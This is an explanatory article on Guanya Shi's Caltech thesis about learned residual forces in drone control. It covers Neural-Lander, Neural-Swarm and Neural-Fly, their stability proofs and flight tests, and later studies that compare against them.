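# Guanya Shi's Caltech thesis on neural control for safe, agile robots

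## What the thesis set out to do, and the control law its methods share

Guanya Shi's *Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments: Towards Unified Theory and Learned Robotic Agility* (2023) is a doctoral thesis in robotics from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). It is about how to put a neural network inside the control loop of a fast-moving robot, usually a small drone, and still prove that the robot will stay close to its planned path. In the control loop, a computer reads the robot's position and speed and sets its motors, many times a second. A bad output from the network can crash a drone, so much of the thesis concerns the conditions that the network and the rest of the controller must meet together.

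Shi defended the thesis on 21 July 2022, though it is dated 2023. His advisers were Soon-Jo Chung, an aerospace roboticist, and Yisong Yue, a machine-learning researcher. Part I presents four methods that Shi calls the Neural-Control Family: Neural-Lander, Neural-Swarm, Neural-Fly and a method for safe exploration, in which a robot with no data collected in advance gathers its own without leaving a set of permitted states. Part II is mostly theory about how guarantees from machine learning translate into guarantees about control.

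Shi adapted the chapters from fourteen co-authored papers and described a personal contribution to each. Shi led the projects behind Neural-Lander (2019), which lands a drone, and the two Neural-Swarm papers (2020 and 2022), on drones flying close together. For these, Shi designed the learning algorithms and their theoretical analysis, as well as the Neural-Swarm controller, and co-designed the Neural-Lander controller. Neural-Fly (2022), which deals with wind, has two equal first authors, Michael O'Connell and Shi. Shi designed its learning algorithm and co-designed the adaptive controller and the experiments. The two safe exploration papers have other first authors, Anqi Liu for one and Yashwanth Kumar Nakka for the other. Shi reports co-designing the algorithm in Liu's paper and contributing to the algorithm and theory in Nakka's.

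Caltech's library record for Shi lists three awards. One, Caltech's Ben P.C. Chou Doctoral Prize in IST (2022), is for outstanding doctoral dissertations in information science and technology. The other two came before the defence, so they honoured Shi's research rather than the finished dissertation. The Simoudis Discovery Prize (2020/2021) is seed money for research that a student or postdoc proposes in big data, machine learning and autonomy, and a faculty committee picks the recipient, according to Caltech's *Prize Fellowships*. Rising Stars in Data Science (autumn 2021 cohort) is a career workshop that the University of Chicago (2021) ran on 11 and 12 November 2021 for doctoral students and postdocs about to move to their next post. Shi's talk there, summarised on the university's *2021 Rising Stars* page, had nearly the same title as the thesis and covered much of the same work. Shi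 is now an assistant professor in the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Why success at games was not enough

The thesis opens with the successes of deep learning in decision making. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the human champion at Go in 2016, an OpenAI robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, and a Sony AI program outraced the best human players in the driving game Gran Turismo in 2022. Shi doubts that such results carry over to aircraft, because in all these settings data is fairly easy to get and failure does little harm. A bizarre move in Go loses a game at worst, and a robot hand that drops the cube can pick it up again. Aircraft designers don't have that room for error, and Shi quotes an aerospace director who would love to use deep learning in making and operating aircraft but says "I need some guarantees."

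Shi illustrates the level of safety required with figures from a talk by the control theorist Richard Murray. In the United States, human-driven cars cause about 7 deaths per billion miles, buses and trains between 0.1 and 0.4, and airplanes 0.07. Shi gives no figure for self-driving cars because, at the time of writing, they had driven far too few miles for a reliable one. This leads to the thesis's motivating question of how a system based on deep learning can be about as safe as a human operator or a classic method while keeping the advantages of learning.

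The question is statistical, but Shi answers it with theorems that bound how far a robot strays from its path under stated assumptions, and with simulations and flight tests on small drones. None of this evidence yields a number comparable to 0.07. An engineer can use it to identify which conditions must hold for the learned part to be trustworthy, which is closer to what the aerospace director was asking for.

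### Known physics plus a learned force

All four methods begin by splitting the robot's equation of motion into a part that physics supplies and a part that it leaves out:

$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = Bu + f(q,\dot q,u,t)$$

$q$ is the robot's position, and the dots mark its velocity and acceleration. $M$ is the inertia, $C$ collects forces that depend on velocity, such as Coriolis forces, and $g$ is gravity. $u$ is the control input, and $B$ describes how the actuators turn that input into force. Together these terms make up the nominal model, the known physics of the robot. The residual force $f$ is any force on the robot that the nominal model does not predict. For a drone it is mostly aerodynamic, such as the extra lift near the ground or the push of a gust. It may depend on position, velocity, the control input and time.

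The neural network learns only $f$. A network that learned the full dynamics, or the motor commands directly, would need extra data to learn what Newton's laws already provide. According to Shi, learning the residual for drone landing takes five minutes of flight data, compared with an hour for the full dynamics. The split also helps with proofs, because the controller for the known part comes from established theory and the network's errors enter the equations in only one place.

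The controller needs a measure of how badly the robot is doing. Write $\tilde q = q - q_d$ for the gap between the actual position and the desired one, $q_d$. Its size is the tracking error. Shi combines this gap with its rate of change into a single quantity, the composite error:

$$s = \dot{\tilde q} + \Lambda \tilde q$$

where $\Lambda$ is a positive gain that the designer chooses. If $s$ is zero, the gap shrinks at a rate of $\Lambda$ times its own size, which means it decays exponentially. If $s$ is merely small, the gap ends up small too, at most about $s$ divided by $\Lambda$ (by the smallest eigenvalue, when $\Lambda$ is a matrix). So the controller can concentrate on driving $s$ down, and the position follows. An equivalent way to write it is $s = \dot q - \dot q_r$, where the reference velocity $\dot q_r = \dot q_d - \Lambda\tilde q$ is the desired velocity plus a correction toward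 the path.

The control law that the methods share is then

$$Bu = M\ddot q_r + C\dot q_r + g - Ks - \hat f$$

The first three terms are the nominal feedforward, the force that would produce the reference motion if the nominal model were the whole truth. The term $-Ks$ is feedback, which pushes against the error in proportion to its size, with $K$ a second positive gain. The last term subtracts the learned residual $\hat f$, the network's estimate of $f$. Putting this law into the equation of motion makes the known terms cancel, and what remains is

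$$M\dot s + Cs + Ks = f - \hat f$$

The right-hand side is the learning error, the difference between the true residual force and its estimate. If this error is zero, $s$ decays to zero. Otherwise, the error acts as a persistent disturbance that the feedback must counteract.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a drone that moves only vertically weighs 10 newtons and has to hold a fixed height close to the ground. The air cushion under its rotors adds a constant 1 newton of lift that the nominal model leaves out. Let $\Lambda = 2$ per second and $K = 5$ newtons for each metre per second of $s$.

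Without the learned term, the drone starts at the right height with a thrust of 10 newtons, equal to its weight. The air cushion adds 1 newton of lift, so the drone rises. Feedback responds only to error, so it doesn't balance the extra lift until $Ks$ reaches 1 newton, at $s = 0.2$. The drone is at rest by then, so $s$ is $\Lambda$ times the height error, and that error is 0.1 metres. The drone stays at this height, with a thrust of 9 newtons.

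If a network predicts 0.9 newtons of the extra lift, the controller reduces thrust by that amount from the outset. Feedback then only has to correct the remaining 0.1 newtons, and the drone settles 1 centimetre too high. A wrong prediction can make the error larger. If the network predicted 1 newton downward, the controller would add thrust when it should reduce it, the learning error would be 2 newtons, and the drone would settle 20 centimetres too high, twice as far off as with no network.

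Raising $K$ tenfold would shrink the offset to 1 centimetre without any learning, but high gains also amplify sensor noise and make delays more dangerous. An integral term, which adds up past error until the offset disappears, also works on a constant force like this one. Shi tried an integral term in flight and found the performance sensitive to tuning, especially when the drone followed a moving path. The real drone showed an offset much like the invented one's in the Neural-Lander landing tests, where it finished 0.13 metres off the ground without a learned term and on the ground with one.

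### What "stable", "robust" and "safe" mean here

Shi defines each of these words precisely. A controller is globally stable, the strong form of stability the thesis aims for, if the tracking error goes to zero wherever the robot starts. It is exponentially stable if the error shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

The learned residual is always wrong to some degree, and a robust controller limits the effect of that error. It shrinks the tracking error exponentially until it falls within an error ball, a region around the planned path whose size is typically proportional to the learning error or to any further disturbance. In the hovering example, the ball has a radius of 10 centimetres without the network and 1 centimetre with the good one. Shi treats exponential stability as critical for control with learned parts because it typically implies this kind of robustness, so the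 network's error only has to be bounded. It may not be possible to know that bound, and the stability theorem for Neural-Lander assumes it.

Safety means that the robot's state (its position and velocity) stays inside a permitted set. The set might exclude collisions with other drones, or landing speeds above some limit. Shi requires this of both the planned path and the path the robot actually flies. The second requirement is harder to meet because the robot may be anywhere in the error ball around the plan. A drone with a 10-centimetre error ball could hit a wall if its plan passes 5 centimetres away, even though its controller is as stable there as in open air. The stability proofs therefore guarantee safety only where the plan leaves enough margin.

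### Two assumptions, and how a quadrotor fits them

Part I makes two assumptions throughout. One is full actuation, which means that the actuators can produce force in every direction in which the robot can move (formally, the rank of $B$ equals the dimension of $q$). The control law needs this because it specifies a particular force $Bu$, and a robot that cannot push in some direction cannot cancel a residual force in that direction, however well the network predicts it. Shi notes that existing methods for robots without full actuation typically need strong prior knowledge of the system.

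The other assumption, full observation, is that the controller can read position and velocity directly. This was close to true in the laboratory, because a motion-capture system tracked the drone. For Neural-Fly's outdoor flights, the researchers used a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a state from noisy sensors, and treated the estimate as the true state. The flights worked, but the proofs do not cover them. Shi points out that in nonlinear systems, a good estimator combined with a good controller can be unstable in the worst case.

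A quadrotor, the four-rotor drone in most of the experiments, does not meet the first assumption as it stands. It can move and turn in six ways and has only four motors, all of which push along the same axis of the body. To go sideways it must first tilt. Shi gets around this with the layered structure that most quadrotors already use:

1. The position controller pretends that the total rotor force can point anywhere. Under that pretence the drone is a fully actuated point mass, and the shared control law gives the desired force, with the learned residual $\hat f_a$ subtracted.
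2. The length of that force sets the total thrust, and its direction sets the attitude, that is, how the drone should tilt.
3. An attitude controller of the same form, with a learned term for unmodelled torque where one is needed, works out the torques that turn the drone to that attitude.
4. A last step solves for the four rotor speeds that give this thrust and these torques.

This simplification works if the drone tilts much faster than the position controller changes its commands. Shi gives typical rates of 400 updates a second for attitude and 50 for position. The layered structure is also practical because common off-the-shelf flight controllers accept thrust and attitude commands and handle the rest. However, it assumes that the attitude controller can follow any command from the position controller, and Shi concedes that it may not suit acrobatics such as flips. A single optimisation-based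 controller that computes motor speeds directly avoids the layering, but its stability is very hard to prove.

Neural-Lander, Neural-Swarm and Neural-Fly use the same control law and differ mainly in what the residual force depends on and how the network learns to estimate it.

| Method | What $f$ depends on |
|---|---|
| Neural-Lander | position, velocity and the control input $u$ |
| Neural-Swarm | position, velocity and the states of neighbouring drones |
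| Neural-Fly | position, velocity and changing conditions such as wind |

The dependence on $u$ complicates Neural-Lander's control law. If the residual force depends on $u$, then so does the learned residual, and $u$ appears on both sides of the control law. The controller then has to choose a motor command using a force prediction that depends on that same command.

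## Keeping a neural network stable in the control loop: Neural-Lander and Neural-Swarm

The extra lift near the ground, called ground effect, depends on how fast the rotors spin. Neural-Lander's network therefore takes the motor command $u$ as an input, along with the drone's height, velocity and attitude. As a result, $u$ appears on both sides of the control law.

### Using the previous command

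Shi gets around this by feeding the network the command from the previous time step:

$$u_k = B^\dagger\left(M\ddot q_r + C\dot q_r + g - Ks - \hat f(q,\dot q,u_{k-1})\right)$$

Here $u_k$ is the current command, $u_{k-1}$ is the previous one, and $B^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $B$, which turns a desired force back into a motor command.

Suppose a drone weighs 10 newtons and ground effect adds a tenth of the rotors' thrust. The drone needs 9.09 newtons of thrust to hover, because 9.09 plus a tenth of itself makes 10. A controller that starts at 10 newtons predicts 1 newton of extra lift and drops to 9. It then predicts 0.9 and moves to 9.1, and the next step takes it to 9.09. Each step cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size. If the extra lift were twice the thrust, each step would double the error and the commands would swing more widely each time.

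Convergence depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on this constant. The network's predictions for two commands differ by at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the commands. The next commands then differ by at most $\gamma\|B^\dagger\|$ times the original difference, where $\|B^\dagger\|$ is the largest factor by which $B^\dagger$ can stretch a vector. When $\gamma\|B^\dagger\|$ is below 1, every step brings any two commands closer together, so all starting points lead to the same solution.

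This argument assumes the drone's state is fixed. In flight, the state keeps changing and the controller takes only one step per update, so the prediction always lags slightly behind the command.

### Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training doesn't keep the Lipschitz constant small, so Shi adds a step that does. The network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and a matrix multiplies that distance by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value). The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms.

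A network with $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ weight matrices. After each training step, Shi's version of spectral normalization scales down any matrix whose spectral norm exceeds $\gamma^{1/(L+1)}$ so that its norm equals that value. The product of the $L+1$ norms is then at most $\gamma$. Neural-Lander's network has four hidden layers and therefore five matrices, so a limit of $\gamma = 0.5$ would cap each matrix's norm at about 0.87.

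The product usually overstates the true Lipschitz constant, because consecutive matrices rarely stretch the same direction most. The limit still holds, but the network may end up smoother than it needs to be. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and tighter estimates are impractically slow to compute during training. Shi considers the overestimate acceptable for networks this small.

### The error ball of Theorem 3.1

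Shi's stability result for this controller, Theorem 3.1, rests on three assumptions. The planned path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration. The command changes by at most $\rho\|s\|$ from one step to the next, where $s$ is the composite error and $\rho$ a small constant. And the learning error stays below some number $\epsilon_m$ everywhere in a compact (closed and bounded) set of states and commands. If $\gamma\|B^\dagger\| < 1$ and $\lambda_{\min}(K) > \gamma\rho$ as well, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is inside an error ball of radius

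$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(M)}{\lambda_{\min}(M)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)\,\big(\lambda_{\min}(K)-\gamma\rho\big)}\;\epsilon_m$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. For a drone's position, $M$ is just its mass in every direction, so the ratio of the two $M$ terms is 1.

The proof follows the quantity $V = \tfrac12 s^\top M s$, which resembles a kinetic energy of the error. Putting the command into the equation of motion gives the same error equation as before, except that the prediction now uses the old command:

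$$M\dot s + Cs + Ks = f(q,\dot q,u_k) - \hat f(q,\dot q,u_{k-1})$$

The right-hand side contains the learning error, which is at most $\epsilon_m$, and the effect of using an old command, which is at most $\gamma\rho\|s\|$. When Shi differentiates $V$, the terms with $C$ cancel, thanks to a standard property of robot dynamics ($\dot M - 2C$ is skew-symmetric). That leaves

$$\dot V \le -\big(\lambda_{\min}(K)-\gamma\rho\big)\|s\|^2 + \epsilon_m\|s\|$$

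so $V$ falls whenever $\|s\|$ is larger than $\epsilon_m/(\lambda_{\min}(K)-\gamma\rho)$. A lemma on differential inequalities turns this into exponential decay, and dividing by $\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)$ converts the limit on $s$ into a limit on the tracking error.

The earlier hovering example had $\Lambda = 2$, $K = 5$ and a learning error of 0.1 newtons. If we add the invented values $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2$, the radius is $0.1 / (2 \times (5-1))$, or 1.25 centimetres, compared with 1 centimetre if the prediction had no lag. With $\rho = 8$ it would be 5 centimetres. At $\rho = 10$ the condition on $K$ fails and the theorem no longer applies.

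### How realistic the assumptions are

Shi does not compute $\epsilon_m$ for any network. The thesis supports the assumption by citing evidence that neural networks predict well on new data from almost the same distribution as their training data. But that evidence is mainly about typical errors, and $\epsilon_m$ is a worst case. A single bad prediction in a corner of the set that the pilot never visited is enough to make it large. Certifying a value would take training data that cover the set densely and a limit on how sharply the true force can vary between data points. Spectral normalization limits only how sharply the network's estimate can vary.

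The proof also assumes that the drone stays inside the set. This is reasonable if the drone starts near its path and the set leaves a margin around that path. If a gust pushes the drone outside the set, the theorem no longer applies.

The assumption about commands is also odd, because it requires the command to stop changing when $s$ is zero, yet a drone that follows a curved path perfectly still has to change its thrust. Shi argues that the command changes little between updates because the position controller updates about 50 times a second and the planned path changes little in that time. This justifies a small constant limit on the change, but not a limit that shrinks with the error. Shi also offers a version with a constant limit. If the command changes by at most $\bar\rho$ per step, the condition on $K$ disappears and $\gamma\bar\rho$ is added to the learning error. With $\bar\rho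 = 0.1$ in the hovering example, the radius is $(0.1 + 0.05)/10$, or 1.5 centimetres. This version seems to describe a real flight better.

Both versions favour a small $\gamma$, but a network that is too smooth can't reproduce a force that changes steeply near the ground, so $\epsilon_m$ grows. Shi describes this trade-off but doesn't measure it. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Neural-ESO*, in landing tests with a spectrally normalized network. Their controller has an observer, which uses the drone's measured motion to estimate any force the network misses. In the conditions used for training, a Lipschitz limit of 1.0 gave the smallest landing error, 0.37 centimetres, compared with 2.73 centimetres at a limit of 0.2 and 1.43 at 2.0. With a slope near the landing spot, which wasn't in the training data, a limit of 0.5 was best. Their network works on rescaled inputs,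 so these values don't carry over to Shi's $\gamma$, but they suggest that the right limit depends on how much the flight conditions will differ from those in training.

### Landing tests

To collect Neural-Lander's training data, an expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram quadrotor by hand for about 350 seconds. The first 250 seconds covered heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres, and the rest consisted of random movements in all directions. Shi calculated the residual force at each moment by subtracting gravity and the nominal rotor thrust from mass times acceleration.

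The trained network matched hovering data near the ground much better than a classical ground-effect formula that assumes steady airflow, but it has no explicit equation to inspect. *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters* (2025) raises this objection to learned predictors in general, along with their need for large datasets, though this network used only six minutes of flight data.

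In the main test, the drone took off to a height of 1 metre and landed again. The baseline was a similar controller without the learned residual. Over 10 runs, Neural-Lander eliminated the baseline's final offset of 0.13 metres and reduced sideways drift by as much as 90 percent. In a separate comparison, simpler models only partly corrected the height error, which was 0.12 metres for the baseline, 0.08 with a constant correction and 0.07 with a linear model.

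In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed partly over a table, where ground effect begins and ends abruptly at the edge. Neural-Lander cut the mean height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. For this test, Shi collected new data and trained a new network with horizontal position among its inputs, so what the network learned was specific to that table and its location.

Shi also reports that networks trained without spectral normalization could produce unexpected commands and crash the drone. These crashes support the theory, but they don't establish how often an unconstrained network would fail, because Shi gives no count of them and no comparison over a set number of flights in which only the normalization changed.

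Zhang and colleagues tested a controller of the same kind on a different drone. They combined a standard proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which responds to errors in position and velocity, with a network trained on ordinary landings over a flat floor. The height errors, in centimetres, were as follows.

| Controller | Landing on a flat floor | Landing near a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
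|---|---|---|---|
| PD only | 10.95 | not given | 4.08 |
| PD and network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| PD, network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

The first column confirms Shi's main result, though an error of about 2.5 centimetres remained. The last column shows the weak point of the theorem's learning-error assumption. In fast flight, the drone performed worse with a network trained on slow landings than with no network. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the network on 30 seconds of fast flight, and the full system's error fell to 0.89 centimetres. So the network could represent the new forces once trained on them.

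Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, found a similar pattern in simulation. Adding a Neural-Lander compensator reduced the landing error from 2.20 to 0.57 metres but raised the take-off error from 0.13 to 0.24. The 2.20-metre landing error is far larger than any in the flight tests, so the sizes mean little for a real drone. Like Zhang's team, they were comparing Neural-Lander with their own method. Still, both studies found that a fixed network can make performance worse outside the task it learned.

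### Neural-Swarm: forces from other drones

A drone's airflow pushes down on any drone flying beneath it, an effect called downwash. With neighbours nearby, the residual force also depends on where they are and how they move, and their number can change during a flight. An ordinary network, however, has a fixed number of inputs. It would also treat the same arrangement of drones as a different situation if two neighbours swapped names.

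Shi handles this with an architecture called deep sets. One network, $\phi$, takes the relative position and velocity of a single neighbour and outputs a list of 20 numbers. The controller adds up these lists over all neighbours, and a second network, $\rho$ (unrelated to the constant in Theorem 3.1), turns the total into a force:

$$\hat f_a = \rho\Big(\sum_{j}\phi(x_{ij})\Big)$$

A sum can have any number of terms, in any order. The simpler method of adding up separate forces would be inaccurate because downwash doesn't combine that way. In one arrangement, the sum of the separate forces differed from the network's prediction by up to 11.4 grams of force, a third of the small drone's weight.

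*Neural-Swarm* (2020) covered only teams of identical drones, and the learned residual cut the worst-case height error by at least half. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020) extended the method to mixed teams, using what Shi calls heterogeneous deep sets. Each type of drone has its own $\phi$, for the disturbance it causes, and its own $\rho$, for how it responds. The model accounts for ground effect and air drag by treating the environment as one more type of neighbour. The environment has a $\phi$ but no $\rho$, because the model doesn't need to predict the forces on it, so two sizes of drone require five networks.

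Shi proves that this structure can represent any continuous function whose value stays the same when neighbours of the same type trade places. This works because well-chosen sums preserve everything except the order. For example, suppose two neighbours each have a single number attached. If the numbers add up to 4 and their squares add up to 10, the numbers must be 1 and 3, though we can't tell from the sums which neighbour has which. The theorem covers only what the networks could represent, and Shi leaves open whether networks trained on a few neighbours will be accurate with many.

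Neural-Swarm doesn't use the drone's own motor command in its prediction, so it doesn't need the fixed-point iteration. It keeps spectral normalization for the stability proof and for better predictions on unseen data. The controller also has integral terms and corrects for the time motors take to change speed.

The data were hard to collect because downwash drives drones apart before they can get close enough to measure it. Shi's team first flew two drones without a network and trained a model on the resulting data. They used that model to fly the drones closer together, collected more data, and repeated the process with more drones. The final dataset covers 12 scenarios with one to three drones, at about 1,000 seconds each. The small drones were 34-gram Crazyflies, and the large ones weighed 67 grams. The networks learned only the vertical force because the horizontal forces were much smaller.

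A motion planner also uses the learned forces. It first builds a tree of possible movements for one drone at a time and discards any that would put too much force on that drone or its neighbours. An optimiser then smooths the paths and reduces the control effort. In a simulation where the drones swapped places, the planner sent a large drone underneath two small ones. A planner that ignored the forces sent it over them, exposing the small drones to downwash above their 5-gram limit. The simulator used the same learned model as the planner, so this comparison shows that the planner accounts for the forces its model predicts, but doesn't test whether those predictions are accurate.

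### How much closer the network lets drones fly

In the flight tests, two or three drones swapped places and briefly lined up vertically, 20 to 30 centimetres apart. The baseline was the same controller with the learned force set to zero. Neural-Swarm lowered the median of the worst height errors in all nine combinations of drones, although not every difference was statistically significant. When a large drone passed over a small one, the median fell from 17 to 7 centimetres.

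With five drones, the method halved the largest height error of a small drone, from 10 to 5 centimetres. With sixteen, it reduced the error by a third, from 15 to 10 centimetres. Some drones in the larger flight had up to 15 neighbours, while no drone in the training data had more than two, and Shi acknowledges that the force predictions were less accurate.

Shi highlights that these sixteen drones flew with a minimum vertical distance of 24 centimetres, where earlier work needed 60 even for two or three. The 60-centimetre figure comes from a different controller, part of a software package called Crazyswarm, and Shi calls the Neural-Swarm baseline "much more robust and efficient". That baseline also flew the sixteen-drone formation without any learned forces, and the small drone whose error Shi reports had more powerful motors than the standard model. The better controller and motors therefore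 probably account for much of the closer spacing. The network's measured contribution is the drop from 15 to 10 centimetres of error. Measuring its effect on spacing directly would require flying both controllers closer and closer until each one failed, and Shi reports no such test.

The 60 centimetres may not have been a physical limit either. *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems* (2025) criticises the separations in common collision-avoidance models as arbitrary values that leave out flight physics. By Shi's own figures, a small Crazyflie hovering 30 centimetres below another experiences only 9 grams of downwash, which its motors can easily overcome.

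Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, have since flown two Crazyflies 10 centimetres apart with less than 30 seconds of training data. They start from a physical formula for downwash and correct it with a network, using only the vertical and horizontal distances between the drones. The average tracking error was 31 percent lower than with controllers that ignored downwash. The result supports Shi's case for combining known physics with a learned force. It also suggests that putting more physics into the force model can greatly reduce the training data needed, at least for a pair of drones.

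Shi considered a simpler method that estimates the disturbance during flight and cancels it without any learning. In close formation the estimates were late and noisy, and Shi reports that the drone quickly crashed. Hsieh, Chee and Hsieh (2025), in *Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations*, had more success with three Crazyflies stacked vertically. They filtered the estimate and passed it to a controller that plans a short way ahead. For the middle drone, the error was 28.5 percent lower than with a downwash model trained on pairs of drones. Using both together made the error 47.9 percent lower than with the trained model alone. The middle drone was the hardest to control because it was disturbed by the drone below as well as the one above, which never happens in data from two drones.

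## Adapting to changing wind: Neural-Fly

The networks in Neural-Lander and Neural-Swarm stay fixed after training, so the same inputs always produce the same force prediction. These predictions fail in wind because the force on a drone depends on its speed through the air, but its sensors measure its speed over the ground.

In an invented example, a drone flies downwind at 2 metres per second, and the wind pushes it with a force, in newtons, of 0.1 times the square of the difference between their speeds. The push is 0.4 newtons in a wind of 4 metres per second and 3.6 newtons in a wind of 8. A fixed network whose only input is the drone's speed, trained equally on both winds, would minimise its squared error by predicting the average, 2 newtons, which is off by 1.6 newtons in either wind.

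Neural-Fly deals with this through adaptive control, which adjusts some of the controller's parameters during operation. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the residual force into two factors:

$$f(q,\dot q,w)\approx\phi(q,\dot q)\,a(w)$$

Here $w$ is the wind, $\phi$ is a neural network trained once before flight, and $a$ is a short list of coefficients that the controller keeps updating in the air. In the invented example the split is exact. With ground speed $v$,

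$$0.1(w-v)^2 = 1\cdot(0.1w^2) + v\cdot(-0.2w) + v^2\cdot(0.1)$$

so $\phi$ is $(1, v, v^2)$ whatever the wind. When the wind rises from 4 to 8 metres per second, only the coefficients change, from $(1.6, -0.8, 0.1)$ to $(6.4, -1.6, 0.1)$. Nobody has such a formula for a real quadrotor in wind, so a network has to learn $\phi$ from data.

Shi proves that a split of this kind can approximate any sufficiently smooth force to any accuracy $\epsilon$. The number of coefficients it needs grows no faster than $(\log(1/\epsilon))^m$, where $m$ is the number of variables that describe the wind. This growth is slow for a steady, uniform wind, which needs few variables, but a swirling gust might need many. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a good split. Neural-Fly uses four coefficients for each direction of force, 12 in all. Its network takes in the drone's velocity, attitude and previous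 motor commands.

### Training the shared network

To collect training data, the team flew a drone between random points for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. This gave 12 minutes of data, or 36,000 measurements.

A drone leans into the wind to hold its course, so its attitude in the training data indicates which wind it is in. This is a form of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A flexible network could fit the training data well by learning to recognise each wind from the lean and output the matching force, using the same coefficients for every wind. But a drone also leans when it accelerates in still air, and the network would then predict a wind force that isn't there.

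The training algorithm, domain adversarially invariant meta-learning (DAIML), is meant to prevent this kind of overfitting. Meta-learning means training a model on several related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. DAIML repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the six winds at random and draw two separate batches of its data, one of 128 measurements and one of 256.
2. Keep $\phi$ fixed and find the coefficients $a^*$ that best fit the forces in the smaller batch. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If $a^*$ is longer than a set limit, scale it down.
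3. Use $a^*$ to predict the forces in the larger batch, and adjust $\phi$ to reduce the error. The adjustment takes into account that a different $\phi$ would have led to a different $a^*$. Spectral normalization limits the network's Lipschitz constant, as in Neural-Lander.
4. Half the time, also train a second network, the discriminator $h$, to predict from the output of $\phi$ which wind the data came from.

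The discriminator affects $\phi$ through the quantity that step 3 minimises:

$$\sum\Big(\|y-\phi(x)a^*\|^2-\alpha\cdot\text{loss}\big(h(\phi(x)),k\big)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the network's input, $y$ the measured force, $k$ the number of the wind, and the last term the discriminator's classification error. Because of the minus sign, $\phi$ scores better when the discriminator does worse. This pushes information about the wind out of $\phi$ and leaves the coefficients to carry it. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, since a large value would make the force predictions worse.

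O'Connell and colleagues compared this with training without the discriminator ($\alpha = 0$). The two performed similarly for the first 300 rounds of training, but after that the network trained with the discriminator had lower error on flights outside the training set. Its coefficients for different winds also separated more cleanly. However, these tests measured force prediction, and the team reports no flights with a network trained at $\alpha = 0$, so it isn't clear how much the discriminator reduces tracking error.

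Some indirect evidence suggests that the training method matters. An earlier version, in *Meta-Learning-Based Robust Adaptive Flight Control Under Uncertain Wind Conditions* (2021), also updated only the network's last layer in flight, but used MAML, a general-purpose meta-learning algorithm. Shi calls the learned representation ineffective and says this version tracked about as well as the baselines.

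### Updating the coefficients in flight

In flight, the controller uses the shared control law with $\hat f = \phi\hat a$, where $\hat a$ is its current estimate of the coefficients. The estimate changes according to

$$\dot{\hat a} = -\lambda\hat a \;-\; P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y) \;+\; P\phi^\top s$$

The first term makes the coefficients decay slowly toward zero. The second compares the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ with $y$, the force calculated from the drone's measured acceleration, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference. $R$ represents the noise in that measurement, so a larger $R$ means smaller corrections. The last term responds to the composite error $s$. If the drone is drifting downwind, the estimate of the wind's force is too low, and this term raises it.

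The matrix $P$ sets how fast each coefficient changes. It works like a running measure of uncertainty:

$$\dot P = -2\lambda P + Q - P\phi^\top R^{-1}\phi P$$

$Q$ continually adds uncertainty because the wind may change, and the last term removes it as measurements come in. Some coefficients may get no useful measurements for a while, because their part of $\phi$ is close to zero on that stretch of the path. The decay keeps their uncertainty from growing without limit, so $P$ settles at $Q/2\lambda$, or about 5 for the values in the flight tests ($Q$ around 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$). Many adaptive controllers avoid the problem by requiring a path that constantly exercises every coefficient, a condition called persistent excitation, but a drone flying to a destination can't always follow such a path.

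Without the tracking term, these equations are a Kalman-Bucy filter, the continuous-time form of the Kalman filter. But a good estimator can still destabilise the drone when its output feeds back into the controller. Write $\tilde a = \hat a - a$ for the error in the coefficients. The tracking error then follows

$$M\dot s + Cs + Ks = -\phi\tilde a + d$$

where $d$ is the representation error, the part of the residual force that $\phi a$ leaves out. Shi adapts the energy argument from Neural-Lander by adding the coefficient error to the energy, $V = s^\top M s + \tilde a^\top P^{-1}\tilde a$. When $V$ is differentiated, the wrong coefficients contribute $-2s^\top\phi\tilde a$, which can be positive and make $V$ grow. The tracking term contributes exactly $+2s^\top\phi\tilde a$, so the two cancel. The remaining terms either shrink $V$ or come from noise, representation error, the decay and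 changes in the wind. Control theorists call an update that uses both kinds of error composite adaptation.

### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

The result of this argument, Theorem 5.1, is that the tracking error shrinks exponentially into an error ball whose radius is at most

$$\sup_t\Big[C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\big(\lambda\|a\|+\|\dot a\|\big)\Big]$$

The radius grows with the representation error $d$, the measurement noise $\epsilon$ and the rate $\dot a$ at which the wind changes the coefficients. The term $\lambda\|a\|$ comes from the decay, which keeps pulling the coefficients away from their correct values. If the wind keeps changing, the radius stays above zero even with a perfect network and noiseless sensors.

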